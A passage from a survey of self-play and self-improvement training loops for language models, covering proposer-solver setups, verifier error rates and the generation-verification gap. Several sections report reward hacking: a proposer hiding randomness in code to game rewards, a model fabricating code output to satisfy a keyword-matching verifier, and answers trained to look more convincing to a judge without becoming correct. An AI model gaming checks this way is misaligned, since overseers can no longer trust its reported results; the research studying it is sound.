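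At first, Cowsik and colleagues considered rewarding the generator for sequences that the learner found hard to predict. This fails for much the same reason as the marble question. A program can print random bytes, which are as hard to predict as anything can be and teach nothing. They replaced difficulty with a measure of learning progress. At round $e$, a program that prints the sequence $y$ earns

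$$r(y) = \left|\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(y;\theta_e)\cdot\big(P_e \odot (\theta_{e/2} - \theta_e)\big)\right|,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the learner's prediction loss, $\theta_e$ is its current weights, $\theta_{e/2}$ is its weights halfway through training so far, and $P_e$ rescales each weight in the way the optimiser does.

Without $P_e$, the product is a first-order estimate of how much the learner's loss on $y$ has changed since the halfway point. For a sequence the learner has already mastered, the gradient is close to zero, so the reward is too. For random bytes, the gradient has no consistent relation to what the learner has been learning, so the product is also small. The reward is large for sequences that the learner hasn't mastered but that resemble what it has recently been improving on. Because of the absolute value, a sequence that pulled the weights directly back towards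 their old position would also get a large reward, which is harder to justify. The researchers chose this formula after trying several at small scale.

The generator trains by reinforcement learning on this reward, with a penalty for longer programs. Each round also includes altered versions of earlier high-scoring programs and replays of old ones, so the generator doesn't forget what worked.

Early in training, the generator found programs that print recognisable mathematical patterns, including geometric sequences by round 256 and the Fibonacci numbers by round 512. Random sampling from the same language, weighted towards shorter programs, produced neither in 164 million attempts. Cowsik and colleagues also trained fresh learners on programs from different stages of the run to test whether the data itself had improved. Learners trained on later programs predicted text, audio and images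 better.

The main test was how well the learner predicts natural data that it has never trained on. Cowsik and colleagues measured its loss on text, images, speech, melodies, DNA and other sequences, and fitted each curve with

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the computation spent, $E$ is the loss that the curve approaches and $\alpha$ sets how quickly it gets there. The loss fell steadily with more computation on all of these kinds of data. Apart from DNA, the values of $\alpha$ were broadly similar, and the researchers call them comparable to those from training directly on natural data. Learners that trained on randomly drawn programs improved much more slowly, so the generator's choices mattered as well as the language. Training on sequences from hand-designed grammars worked better for text and code, and self-play worked better for images, music and speech.

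The learner could also learn a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Given enough examples, it reversed strings and looked up stored items almost perfectly, and it added numbers with partial success at first and growing confidence later. Learners trained on random programs showed little sign of this ability.

This is good evidence that some of what models learn from natural data is general structure, such as copying and nesting, that a loop can also generate for itself. But a similar $\alpha$ means only that the loss falls at a similar rate. The learner may still predict text less well than a model trained on text, and Cowsik and colleagues expect its loss to level off at a higher value. They also chose training settings partly by checking the loss on web text and DNA, so the experiment used a little information about natural data. All their models had fewer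 than 25 million weights and read at most 4,096 bytes at a time, and it is an open question whether the pattern holds for larger models.

Cowsik and colleagues don't propose the method as a replacement for natural data, because computation alone can't reveal facts about a particular world, such as the name of a city or the side effects of a drug. Those facts have to come from outside the loop, for instance from documents that a proposer turns into problems.

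## Building tasks from documents, code and tools

When a model writes questions and answer keys from memory, the questions hard enough to be useful for training have less reliable keys. Many proposer rewards aim for questions the model gets right about half the time, but if the same model writes the key in a single attempt, the key is also wrong about half the time. If a question is so easy that the key is always right, the solver always answers it correctly and learns nothing. A majority vote makes the key more reliable but doesn't remove this tradeoff.

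*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls this condition information symmetry and argues that it pushes a loop towards simpler and more repetitive questions. According to *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the repetition arises because a model given only a general instruction to write varied tasks puts most of its probability on a few familiar patterns.

Outside material can give the proposer something the solver lacks, whether new information, a check on the answers, or both. The Python interpreter in Absolute Zero supplies an exact check but very little information. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* points out that a person who could only interact with Python would learn the language thoroughly but nothing about the large programs people have built with it.

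### Questions from documents the solver can't see

In SPICE, one model plays both roles, and only the proposer can read the source document.

1. The loop draws a passage of up to about 6,000 tokens from a collection of 20,000 web documents.
2. The proposer writes a question and takes the answer from the passage. The question either has four options or asks for a number, an expression or a short piece of text.
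3. The solver answers the question eight times without the passage, and a program compares its answers with the key.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the solver for correct answers, and the proposer most for questions that the solver gets right half the time.

One passage gave the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer generated a question about the diameter of the Moon, which the passage stated. Later, it generated a question about how far an alien planet is from a star the size of the Sun, given that the planet's moon exactly covers the star. The expected answer was still a figure from the passage, but the solver had to recall the Sun's diameter and work out the distance from the proportions.

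The table gives average scores on 11 tests, seven in mathematics and four in general reasoning. Liu, Jin and colleagues reran the other methods.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 43.0 |
| R-Zero | 39.5 | 46.3 |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7 | 46.5 |
| Questions from a fixed 32-billion-weight model | 43.0 | 45.6 |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 48.7 |

Documents account for less than half of SPICE's gain on the smaller model. Without them, the same loop scored 40.7, compared with 43.9 with them in that experiment (the main comparison gives 44.9 for the full method). Replacing the proposer's reward with the one from Absolute Zero lowered the score slightly more, by about four points. A good part of SPICE's lead over earlier loops therefore seems to come from how it trains the proposer.

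The subject of the documents also mattered. The table shows the smaller model's averages after training on different collections.

| Documents | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.3 | 27.9 |
| General documents only | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| Mathematical documents only | 53.4 | 29.8 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

This could mean that the model learned facts from the documents, or that it got practice with the right kind of question. The training method makes the second more likely. The solver never reads the passage, so it can learn a fact only by producing the right answer and getting a reward for it. If all eight attempts fail, it learns nothing from the question. On four-option questions, the solver can learn a new fact by guessing, because eight blind guesses include at least one correct answer 90% of the time. On other questions, SPICE mostly strengthens knowledge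 that the model can already sometimes retrieve.

The documents therefore provide a check more reliably than they provide information, but the check can fail if the passage is wrong or the proposer misreads it.

### Long texts

A solver that answers questions about long documents must be able to see them, so *SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) separates the roles of proposer and solver in another way. The proposer starts with five documents from a larger cluster and writes a question with a reference answer. The solver gets the whole cluster and has to find the relevant passages among the distracting ones. The loop discards questions that the model can answer without any documents, because those test its memory instead of its reading.

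The answers are harder to check here because two correct answers can use different words. A simple program checks whether the reference answer appears in the solver's text. The same model also acts as verifier, judging eight times whether the solver's answer means the same thing as the reference answer. The solver gets the reward if the program finds a match or most of the judgments are positive.

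Training the verifier on its own majority vote could reinforce its mistakes. SPELL limits this by training it mainly on cases where the majority agrees with the program. Skipping that step lowered the average score by 1.5 points, and removing the verifier lowered it by 3.2. Replacing the program with a much larger outside judge, gpt-oss-120b, brought no further gain.

Across 12 open models and six tests, the loop helped weaker models most. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 38.2 to 47.2, while Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a strong reasoning model, gained only 2.0 points. The Qwen3 model's pass@8 rose much more, from 66.9 to 74.5, so after training it found more answers within eight attempts, but each attempt was not much more reliable. This is unusual, because self-training often mainly improves reliability.

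Yang, Shen and colleagues also trained models on a fixed set of questions that the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 wrote from the same documents. This worked as well as SPELL for the Qwen2.5-7B base model but produced no gain for the strong reasoning model. This is some evidence that a proposer that adapts to the solver becomes more useful as the solver improves. Freezing the proposer lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score by 4.6 points, the largest drop from removing any part of SPELL.

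SPELL trained a model on inputs of up to 16,000 tokens, and the gains held on inputs of up to 100,000. The documents supply the subject matter and the reference answers, but the model reads them each time. The loop teaches it to use information in its input, so it doesn't need to store the documents' contents in its weights.

### Breaking and repairing real software

Software repair tasks are hard to collect, and *Socratic-SWE* (2026) describes good ones as scarce. A useful task needs a working project, a bug, and tests that detect the bug. In Self-play SWE-RL, one model with 32 billion weights both creates the bugs and fixes them. The method needs only Docker images, which package a program's code with everything needed to run it.

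1. The proposer explores the code and works out how to run its tests.
2. It breaks the program, either by deleting code or by undoing changes from the project's history. It then removes or weakens some of the tests that would reveal the bug.
3. Software checks that the tests pass on the original program and that some fail on the broken one. It also restores each changed file separately, and at least one failing test has to pass each time, which shows that every changed file contributes to the bug.
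4. The solver gets the broken program and the removed tests, which show what the program should do. It typically makes eight separate attempts at a repair.
5. Software restores the original test files and runs them. An attempt earns +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise.

Like Alice's tasks in asymmetric self-play, every bug has a solution, because restoring the original program repairs it. The loop deletes the project's history before the solver starts, so the solver can't look up the original code.

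Some of the solver's failed repairs become new bugs for it to fix. These bugs look more like a programmer's mistakes than a missing block of code does.

In the December 2025 paper, training raised the model's solve rate by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731. The researchers put the typical noise on SWE-bench Verified at about two points. Throughout training, the model outperformed one trained on human-written issue descriptions and tests using the same images. Both benchmarks use issue descriptions, which the self-play model never trained on.

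SWE-bench Verified is now much less trusted. OpenAI examined 138 of its problems that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* in September 2026. These faults weaken the absolute scores more than the comparison between two models that started from the same weights. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro gives that comparison some independent support.

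When the proposer was simply asked to insert a bug, it tended to make one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned least. The solver learned more when the proposer deleted larger pieces of code, and most when it mixed deletions with reversed historical changes. Rewarding the proposer for difficulty hardly mattered, as a version that rewarded every valid bug equally did almost as well. This agrees with the results of Absolute Zero but not with those of SPICE, perhaps because instructions to delete substantial code already rule out most trivial tasks.

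Real software projects give the loop both information and a way to check the model's work. The model can learn from them how large programs fit together, which it can't learn from the rules of a programming language. The projects also contain tests that people wrote, so the loop still depends on human work even though it doesn't need human-written task descriptions.

The check has two weaknesses. *SWE-growth* (2026), a later paper on self-play for software repair, warns that passing the tests does not guarantee that a repair is correct or secure. The proposer could also exploit the tests. Its average reward is highest when the solver succeeds about 20% of the time, so it could write code that fails at random 80% of the time and hide the randomness so well that the solver can't find it. The proposer would then earn the highest possible average reward while the solver learned nothing.

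Requiring tests to give the same result every time doesn't fully prevent this, because the code can compute a seemingly random result from its own text. The paper presents the problem as a theoretical danger. It recommends tying the proposer to varied real code and stopping its training before it moves far from its original instructions.

### Tools, real and invented

Some loops teach a model to call tools, such as a calculator or a booking service, in a fixed format. In Tool-R0, separate copies of one model act as proposer and solver. The proposer's prompt specifies a subject area, the number of available tools and the number of calls needed, which keeps the proposer from repeating a few familiar tasks. The proposer writes a user's request, a list of tools and the correct call or calls.

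For example, the request might be to book a table for 4 at Luigi's on Friday. The correct call would name the booking tool and give it the restaurant, the number of guests and the day. A program checks that the tool is available, that the call contains every required field, and that its values appear in the request. The solver rates whether the call makes sense for the request. It also attempts each task repeatedly to measure its difficulty, and the loop later keeps only tasks on which the solver's answers consistently match the proposer's call.

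Acikgoz and colleagues report a 92.5% relative improvement over the starting model across their tests, and better results than models trained on existing tool-use data. A relative improvement of that size could be a rise from 20% to 38.5% or from 40% to 77%. They also found that the two roles needed separate weights, as in R-Zero, whereas SPICE, SPELL and Self-play SWE-RL each use one set for both.

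The reward compares the solver's tool call with the proposer's, so it doesn't depend on what the tool does when it runs. The proposer can make up a booking service that doesn't exist, and the task still gives the solver practice in choosing a tool and filling in its fields. Tool-R0 therefore checks the form and consistency of each task but gets no new information about the world. It can't teach the model what to do when a real service returns an error that doesn't appear in the proposer's tasks.

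Earlier loops used narrower sets of tools. Acikgoz and colleagues describe Agent0, from 2025, as self-play with Python coding tools for mathematics, and Dr. Zero as a similar approach to answering questions with search. The choice of tool affects what such a loop could learn, because Python can give a model exact calculations and search can bring in facts the model doesn't know.

| Loop | Outside material | New information | Check on the answer |
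|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | Web documents | Some, but the solver never reads it | Answer taken from the document |
| SPELL | Clusters of documents | Yes, in the solver's input | Text match, plus the model's own votes |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Real software projects | Yes, in the code the solver works on | Running the tests |
| Tool-R0 | Task settings and format rules | Almost none | Form and consistency only |

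### Turning a passage into training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a method that directly trains a model to remember a particular document, which none of the previous loops does. The model writes its own study material, and its reward depends on how much it knows after training on that material.

SEAL has two nested loops. In the inner one, the model reads a passage $C$ and writes a "self-edit" $E$, usually a list of statements that follow from the passage. Fine-tuning on this text changes the weights from $\theta$ to

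$$\theta' = \text{FineTune}(\theta, E).$$

The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy is the reward for the self-edit. The outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. It samples five for each of 50 passages, keeps the best one for each passage, and fine-tunes the original model to write those. This is the filtering method of ReST-EM, except that it selects self-edits by how well the updated model performs instead of selecting correct answers. Zweiger and colleagues also tried GRPO, but found it unstable in this setting.

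The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and SQuAD, a set of passages with human-written questions. The table gives accuracy on 974 questions about 200 new passages. The model learned the passages either one at a time, starting afresh for each, or all 200 together.

| Training text | One passage at a time | All 200 together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's statements | 39.7% | 41.0% |
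| Passage and GPT-4.1's statements | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped the model answer questions, probably because the update mainly made that particular wording more likely. Training on several restatements of the facts helped much more. Learning to write better self-edits added another 7.3 points when the model trained on one passage at a time, but only 2.8 points when it trained on all 200 together, where most of the gain came from simply asking for the statements. SEAL's 0.7-point lead over GPT-4.1 in the first column amounts to about seven questions, too few to say that its text was better.

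Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds for the main results and found diminishing returns after that. They suggest the model quickly settles on a style that breaks the passage into short, easily learned facts.

In another experiment, a model with one billion weights chose how to train itself on small grid puzzles from the ARC benchmark, including the learning rate and ways to produce extra examples, such as rotating the grids. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, up from 20% before the outer loop. The test used only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the researchers had selected puzzles that a hand-chosen setup could solve.

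SEAL gets new information from an outside passage and a check from the questions that come with it. This limits the method, because most documents don't come with questions. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own while it can still see the passage, much as SPICE's proposer does.

The check also takes a lot of computation. Comparing a maths answer with a stored one takes almost none, but evaluating a self-edit requires a short training run and a test, about 30 to 45 seconds in all. Each round tests 250 self-edits three times each to reduce noise, and these 750 runs take about six hours on two H100 chips. Once trained, the model needs only one self-edit and one update for a new passage.

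The larger problem is that the model forgets earlier passages as updates accumulate. Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on a series of passages, retesting it on all the earlier ones after each update. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell, although it didn't collapse. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what a network learned before. SEAL's reward covers only the current passage, so a self-edit that teaches that passage well scores highly even if it erases what the model learned from others.

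*STABLE* (2025) adds a gate to SEAL that tests each update and rejects or scales down those that would do too much damage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest changing the reward itself, so that the model loses points when it gets worse on earlier passages. Both approaches need a measure of what the model has forgotten. If that measure is accuracy on every earlier passage, each new update takes more computation to test than the last.

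## How much a loop depends on its verifier

Documents, software tests and interpreters give a loop a check from outside the model, but these checks make mistakes, and the mistakes do more damage on harder problems. Suppose that 20% of a model's attempts are correct, and that the verifier accepts 90% of the correct attempts and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 180 correct and 80 wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted attempts are correct. On harder problems, where only 5% of attempts are correct, the same verifier accepts 45 correct and 95 wrong ones, so only 32% of the accepted attempts are correct.

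In general, if a share $s$ of attempts is correct and the verifier accepts a share $a$ of the correct ones and $b$ of the wrong ones, the correct share of the accepted attempts is

$$\frac{sa}{sa + (1-s)b}.$$

Acceptance by the verifier multiplies the odds that an attempt is correct by $a/b$, which is 9 here. When the model rarely solves a problem, the starting odds are so low that most accepted attempts are still wrong. The table gives the share of accepted attempts that are correct for three verifiers.

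| Correct attempts | Accepts 90% of correct, 10% of wrong | Accepts 90% of correct, 1% of wrong | Accepts 45% of correct, 1% of wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 98% |
| 20% | 69% | 96% | 92% |
| 5% | 32% | 83% | 70% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% | 31% |

The last verifier rejects more than half of the correct attempts, yet on hard problems it produces much cleaner data than the first. A loop can make up for rejected correct attempts by sampling more, but sampling more doesn't remove the wrong attempts it accepts, so strictness matters most on hard problems.

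Training on a dataset that is only 32% correct should still help at first, because just 5% of the model's own outputs are correct. Results in later rounds depend on whether the verifier keeps making the same mistakes.

### Random errors and repeated errors

A verifier that accepts 10% of wrong attempts might accept each one with a 10% chance, or it might always accept one kind of mistake that makes up a tenth of the wrong attempts. The table follows both cases, starting with 20% of attempts correct, and assumes that each round's model exactly reproduces the mix of attempts that the verifier accepted.

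| | Random errors | One kind of mistake always accepted |
|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 69% | 69% |
| After round 2 | 95% | 67% |
| After round 3 | 99% | 65% |

The two verifiers perform the same in the first round. In the second case, though, the only wrong attempts left after that round are the kind the verifier accepts, so its error rate on wrong attempts rises from 10% to 100%. The share of correct attempts then slowly shrinks, because the verifier still rejects a tenth of them.

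*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses random verifier errors under GRPO, in a simplified model with one good and one bad outcome. The bad outcome becomes rarer whenever Youden's index, $J = a - b$, is above zero. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. In their main experiment, they reversed every test result for a whole group of attempts with some probability, which flips the sign of every GRPO score in the group. At a 20% error rate, the average update therefore points in the same direction as usual but is 60% as large.

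With a verifier that was wrong up to 20% of the time, Qwen3-8B scored within one point of its score when trained with correct results. At 30% the gap was within about two points, and at 40% the model was clearly worse. The gaps up to 30% are smaller than the uncertainty, and at 20% the results are compatible with a loss of nearly three points. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so their main experiment doesn't cover a verifier that keeps making the same mistakes.

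In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built consistent errors into a verifier for arithmetic problems. When the verifier wrongly rejected correct answers in one format, the model learned to avoid that format and eventually caught up with normal training. When the verifier accepted answers that were merely close, by about step 50 it was accepting almost every wrong answer the model gave, and accuracy levelled off below that of normal training.

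In two other runs, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy again levelled off early. When the word was "python", the model began writing code that it couldn't run and making up the output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. A verifier's error rate at the start is therefore a poor predictor of how training will end. The outcome depends more on which behaviour the error rewards and whether that behaviour gets in the way of solving the problem.

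### Errors in software tests

The tests in SWE-bench Verified reject some correct repairs, but they also accept wrong ones, which matters more for training by the arithmetic above. *RoboBugBench* (2026) collects several findings on this. In one, the tests for 77% of the problems accepted at least one incorrect repair, and in another, 29.6% of the repairs counted as successes behaved differently from the reference solution. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a lower figure, that an average of 7.8% of the passing repairs from three systems were wrong. The figures differ partly because they measure different things. A test suite that would accept a wrong repair does no harm until a model writes that repair, and a repair that behaves differently from the reference solution isn't always wrong.

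Training data has the same fault. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 5,016 recorded attempts from the SWE-smith training set and judged 324 of the rewarded repairs to be wrong. For 290 of these, the auditors produced a new test that exposed the error. They also tried to pass the tests of 100 SWE-bench Pro V2 tasks with wrong repairs, and succeeded on 23. Models made all of these judgments, so they too contain errors, although a test that fails when run is firm evidence. Checks on model-written tests can be weak as well. The reward for *Kimi-Dev* (2025), a coding model, accepted some that had gaps in coverage.

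Repairing faulty tasks is slow. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of 2,265 tasks from another training set, SWE-Gym. The auditors counted a suspected error only after reproducing it by running code. They then tried to fix tasks by adding the missing requirement to the description without giving away the solution, but only 184 of 588 attempts passed all their checks.

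In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether such faults harm training. He trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-weight coding model on rewards from MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, and another on rewards from a stronger set of about 105 per problem, and repeated the comparison with five random seeds. The model trained on the original tests earned rewards for thousands of programs that failed the stronger tests, and 47.6% of those programs were actually wrong. Yet after 400 steps, the model trained on the stronger tests was only 0.2 points ahead on new problems, and the experiment makes a gap above 0.75 points unlikely.

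These errors were of a different kind from those behind the collapses that Egashira and colleagues produced, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Egashira's trick worked on every problem, so rewarding it always pushed the model in the same direction. Zhang's wrong programs looked like ordinary mistakes specific to each problem, and the untrained model already made them. Zhang found no sign that the model learned to exploit the tests. He limits the finding to small models and short training, and a stronger model trained for longer might well discover a trick that works across problems.

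### The gap between generating and verifying

When the model is its own verifier, the question is whether it judges answers better than it writes them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap. Let $J(f)$ be the average score of answers from model $f$, and let $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ be the same answers after model $g$ has filtered or reweighted them. Then

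$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w(\hat u_g)]) - J(f).$$

In their example, a model answers a question about babysitting wages five times and gets it right three times, or 60%. The verifier accepts three of the answers, two of which are right, so accuracy after filtering is 66.7% and the gap is 6.7 points. In the notation of the first formula, filtering gives a gap of

$$\frac{s(1-s)(a-b)}{sa+(1-s)b},$$

which is positive only if the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. It is also zero if the model is always right or always wrong.

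After one round, some of the models improved by more than the gap, because fine-tuning also taught them to put answers in the format that the test expected. Measuring the gap separately from the training step avoids the common mistake of attributing this extra improvement to the gap.

Song and colleagues measured the gap for several families of open models, with 128 answers to each question. Most of the smallest models had no gap, even though they solved some of the problems. On maths problems, models pretrained with more computation had a larger gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement. The gap widened with a better verifier and narrowed with a better solver, presumably because a better solver's mistakes are harder to spot. With one multiple-choice method of judging, Qwen2-7B had a gap of 4.7 points on GSM8K when it judged its own answers and 11.5 points when the 72-billion-weight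 version judged them. When the 0.5-billion-weight version judged the largest model's answers, the gap was −4.1 points, so filtering made the answers worse.

The task mattered as much as the model. On trivia questions, the 72-billion-weight Qwen2 was right 41% of the time, but its gap was below one point, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, the same model solved only 9%, and filtering added 17 points. Smaller models had no gap on sudoku, although checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. Song and colleagues suggest that the training data contains examples of people checking maths but few of people checking sudoku.

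The gap between filtered and unfiltered answers closed quickly as the loop repeated. On GSM8K, it had almost disappeared after two or three rounds for Qwen1.5 models of all sizes from 7 to 72 billion parameters. At that point, training on the filtered answers should help no more than training on unfiltered ones.

The gap between a solver and its verifier can close because the solver has caught up or because its wrong answers have become more convincing. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, deliberately produced the second result. Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer GSM8K questions without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%, and trained it with DPO on its own judgments. The share of answers that the model, acting as judge, accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. These figures imply that 28% of accepted answers were right before training and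 21% after.

Even when three judges from different model families all had to agree, they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training. Song and colleagues found that combining several ways of judging widens the gap, but they measured this on answers from models that hadn't been trained to get those judges' approval.

To fix this, Zhou made the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. It then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the result. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so it can't accept wrong answers more often than it fails to solve those problems itself. In this experiment, the judge could solve about 93% of them because it was allowed to reason and the solver was not. In an ordinary loop, the judge would have no such advantage. On a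 problem that the model solves 5% of the time, the upper limit on the judge's error rate would be 95%.

### A model of where the loop stops

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turn the idea of a closing gap into equations. They measure ability by uncertainty, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to its answers, so lower is better. $U_s$ is the uncertainty of one sampled answer. $U_v$ is the uncertainty of the answer that the model picks from several after scoring them. The difference $G = U_s - U_v$ drives the improvement:

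$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E, \qquad E \approx kG - b,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast the solver and the verifier improve, and $k$ and $b$ are constants. If the solver improves faster than the verifier ($\alpha > \beta$), the gap shrinks exponentially until it reaches $b/k$, where $E$ is zero and both stop improving. The solver's uncertainty ends at

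$$U_{s,\infty} = U_{s,0} - \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\left(G_0 - \frac{b}{k}\right),$$

where the subscript 0 marks starting values.

For example, suppose the solver starts at 1.0 and the verifier at 0.6, with $b/k = 0.1$. If the verifier never improves ($\beta = 0$), the solver stops at 0.7, just short of the verifier's level. If the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, the solver reaches 0.4. The limit therefore depends on the verifier's starting lead and on how fast it improves relative to the solver.

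Sun and colleagues trained small Phi and Llama models for ten passes and found that exponential curves fitted the uncertainties well, explaining over 90% of the variation for Phi-4-mini. Phi-4-mini's accuracy on its training problems rose from 30% to 45% on MATH and from 73% to 89% on GSM8K. Replacing some of the chosen answers with those of DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, added one to three points on MATH but almost nothing on GSM8K, where it slightly hurt Llama. Whether these answers came early or late in training made little difference, as the equations predict.

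The equations describe a loop that levels off but don't explain why it does. Sun and colleagues call their approach phenomenological. A curve with several adjustable constants will fit most processes that slow down smoothly. Uncertainty is also a poor stand-in for ability, for the same reason that confidence is a risky reward. Both quantities can only approach their limits, so the equations can't produce a collapse.

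### Checking the problems as well as the answers

Loops that generate their own problems often use a data gate to keep out bad ones. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of the gate with the effect of the rewards, using one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, as both proposer and solver on two tasks.

The coding task is the same as Absolute Zero's deduction puzzles, in which the solver predicts a Python program's output. That output can vary between runs, for instance when the program prints an unordered set. The second task has the same structure but uses a tiny language that Pu and colleagues invented, with 15 operations on two whole numbers. The model can't have seen this language before, and every valid expression in it evaluates to exactly one whole number.

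With the gate on, a program is accepted only if it runs and gives the same output twice, as in Absolute Zero, while with the gate off, anything the software can parse is accepted. Each role also has two possible rewards. The solver earns either a grounded reward for matching the program's real output or an intrinsic reward equal to the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer. The proposer earns more when the solver fails by missing either the real output (grounded) or the output the proposer claimed (intrinsic).

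The table gives the final accuracy of the seven combinations. The untrained model scored about 0.14 on the coding task and 0.53 on the invented language.

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Coding | Invented language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
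| Intrinsic | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On the coding task, every run with the gate learned and every run without it collapsed, whatever the rewards. With the gate on, a solver rewarded only for agreeing with itself did nearly as well as a grounded solver, which had access to the real outputs. With the gate off, the first solver learned to always give the same answer, so its intrinsic reward reached its maximum within about 200 steps while its accuracy went to zero. The grounded solver failed because the training set filled with programs whose output depended on chance or on details of how Python displays numbers, and no answer to those was reliably right.

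On the invented language, a solver trained with the grounded reward but no gate didn't collapse, and stayed close to its starting level. Each expression in that language has only one result, which already provides most of what the gate does. The claim that no reward is enough without a gate therefore holds for the coding task but not for this one. With the gate, scores rose by only 7 to 10 points on a test of 150 problems, where chance could easily shift a score by four.

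Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more than the reward. This is convincing for their setting, but a clean set of problems doesn't always protect a loop. In the majority-vote training, the model ended up giving the same answer to everything, even though the problems came from existing contests and not from the model. The gate experiment trained one small model on short programs for at most 700 steps, and the results table doesn't include variation between runs.

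Unexpectedly, with the gate off and an intrinsic solver reward, the coding run collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward was grounded. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They think a grounded proposer writes clean, well-defined programs, so the solver's attempts quickly come to agree. This is hard to reconcile with their other explanation, that agreement is easiest on ambiguous problems. On the invented language, by contrast, the run with the grounded proposer ended higher (0.38 against 0.18). The effect may be real on the coding task, but the cause is unclear.

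They then made the gate leak by admitting each invalid problem with probability $\varepsilon$, with intrinsic rewards for both roles. A 5% leak widened the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training problems from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on new output-prediction problems hardly changed (0.674 to 0.668). That accuracy was still 0.651 at a 20% leak but only 0.004 at 40%. An average over a broader mix of tests would have hidden this collapse, because at 40% it was still slightly above its starting value (0.329 against 0.313). The reward gap was a much earlier warning sign, but measuring it requires the true outputs, which a purely intrinsic loop doesn't have.

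A verifier that admits all valid problems and 40% of invalid ones has $J = 0.6$, and the theory for random errors predicts that learning should continue. Pu and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since invalid problems change the proposer, which then writes more of them. The effect shown in the opening arithmetic probably contributes too. If 80% of the proposer's problems were invalid, this verifier would produce a training set that was 62% invalid.

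In a final test, they kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then opened it by 5%. After 500 steps, accuracy was 0.48, compared with 0.69 under a strict gate. But a 5% leak from the start had done almost no harm, and the two results are hard to reconcile unless timing matters a great deal or single runs vary a lot.

### Training the verifier

One way to improve a loop held back by a weak verifier is to train a better verifier. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that alternating between training a 1.5-billion-weight model to solve problems and training it to check its own solutions raised its average accuracy from 20.2% to 22.7%. Wu and Raghunathan (2026) describe a larger effort, Self-Trained Verification (STV), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*.

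A wrong final answer doesn't show where the reasoning failed. During training, STV uses a reference solution to find the error. One copy of the model, the teacher, reads the problem, an attempt and the reference solution, then writes a verdict with feedback. The student sees only the problem and the attempt, so it can work without the reference after training. It learns from the teacher by on-policy self-distillation and also earns a reward when its verdict is correct.

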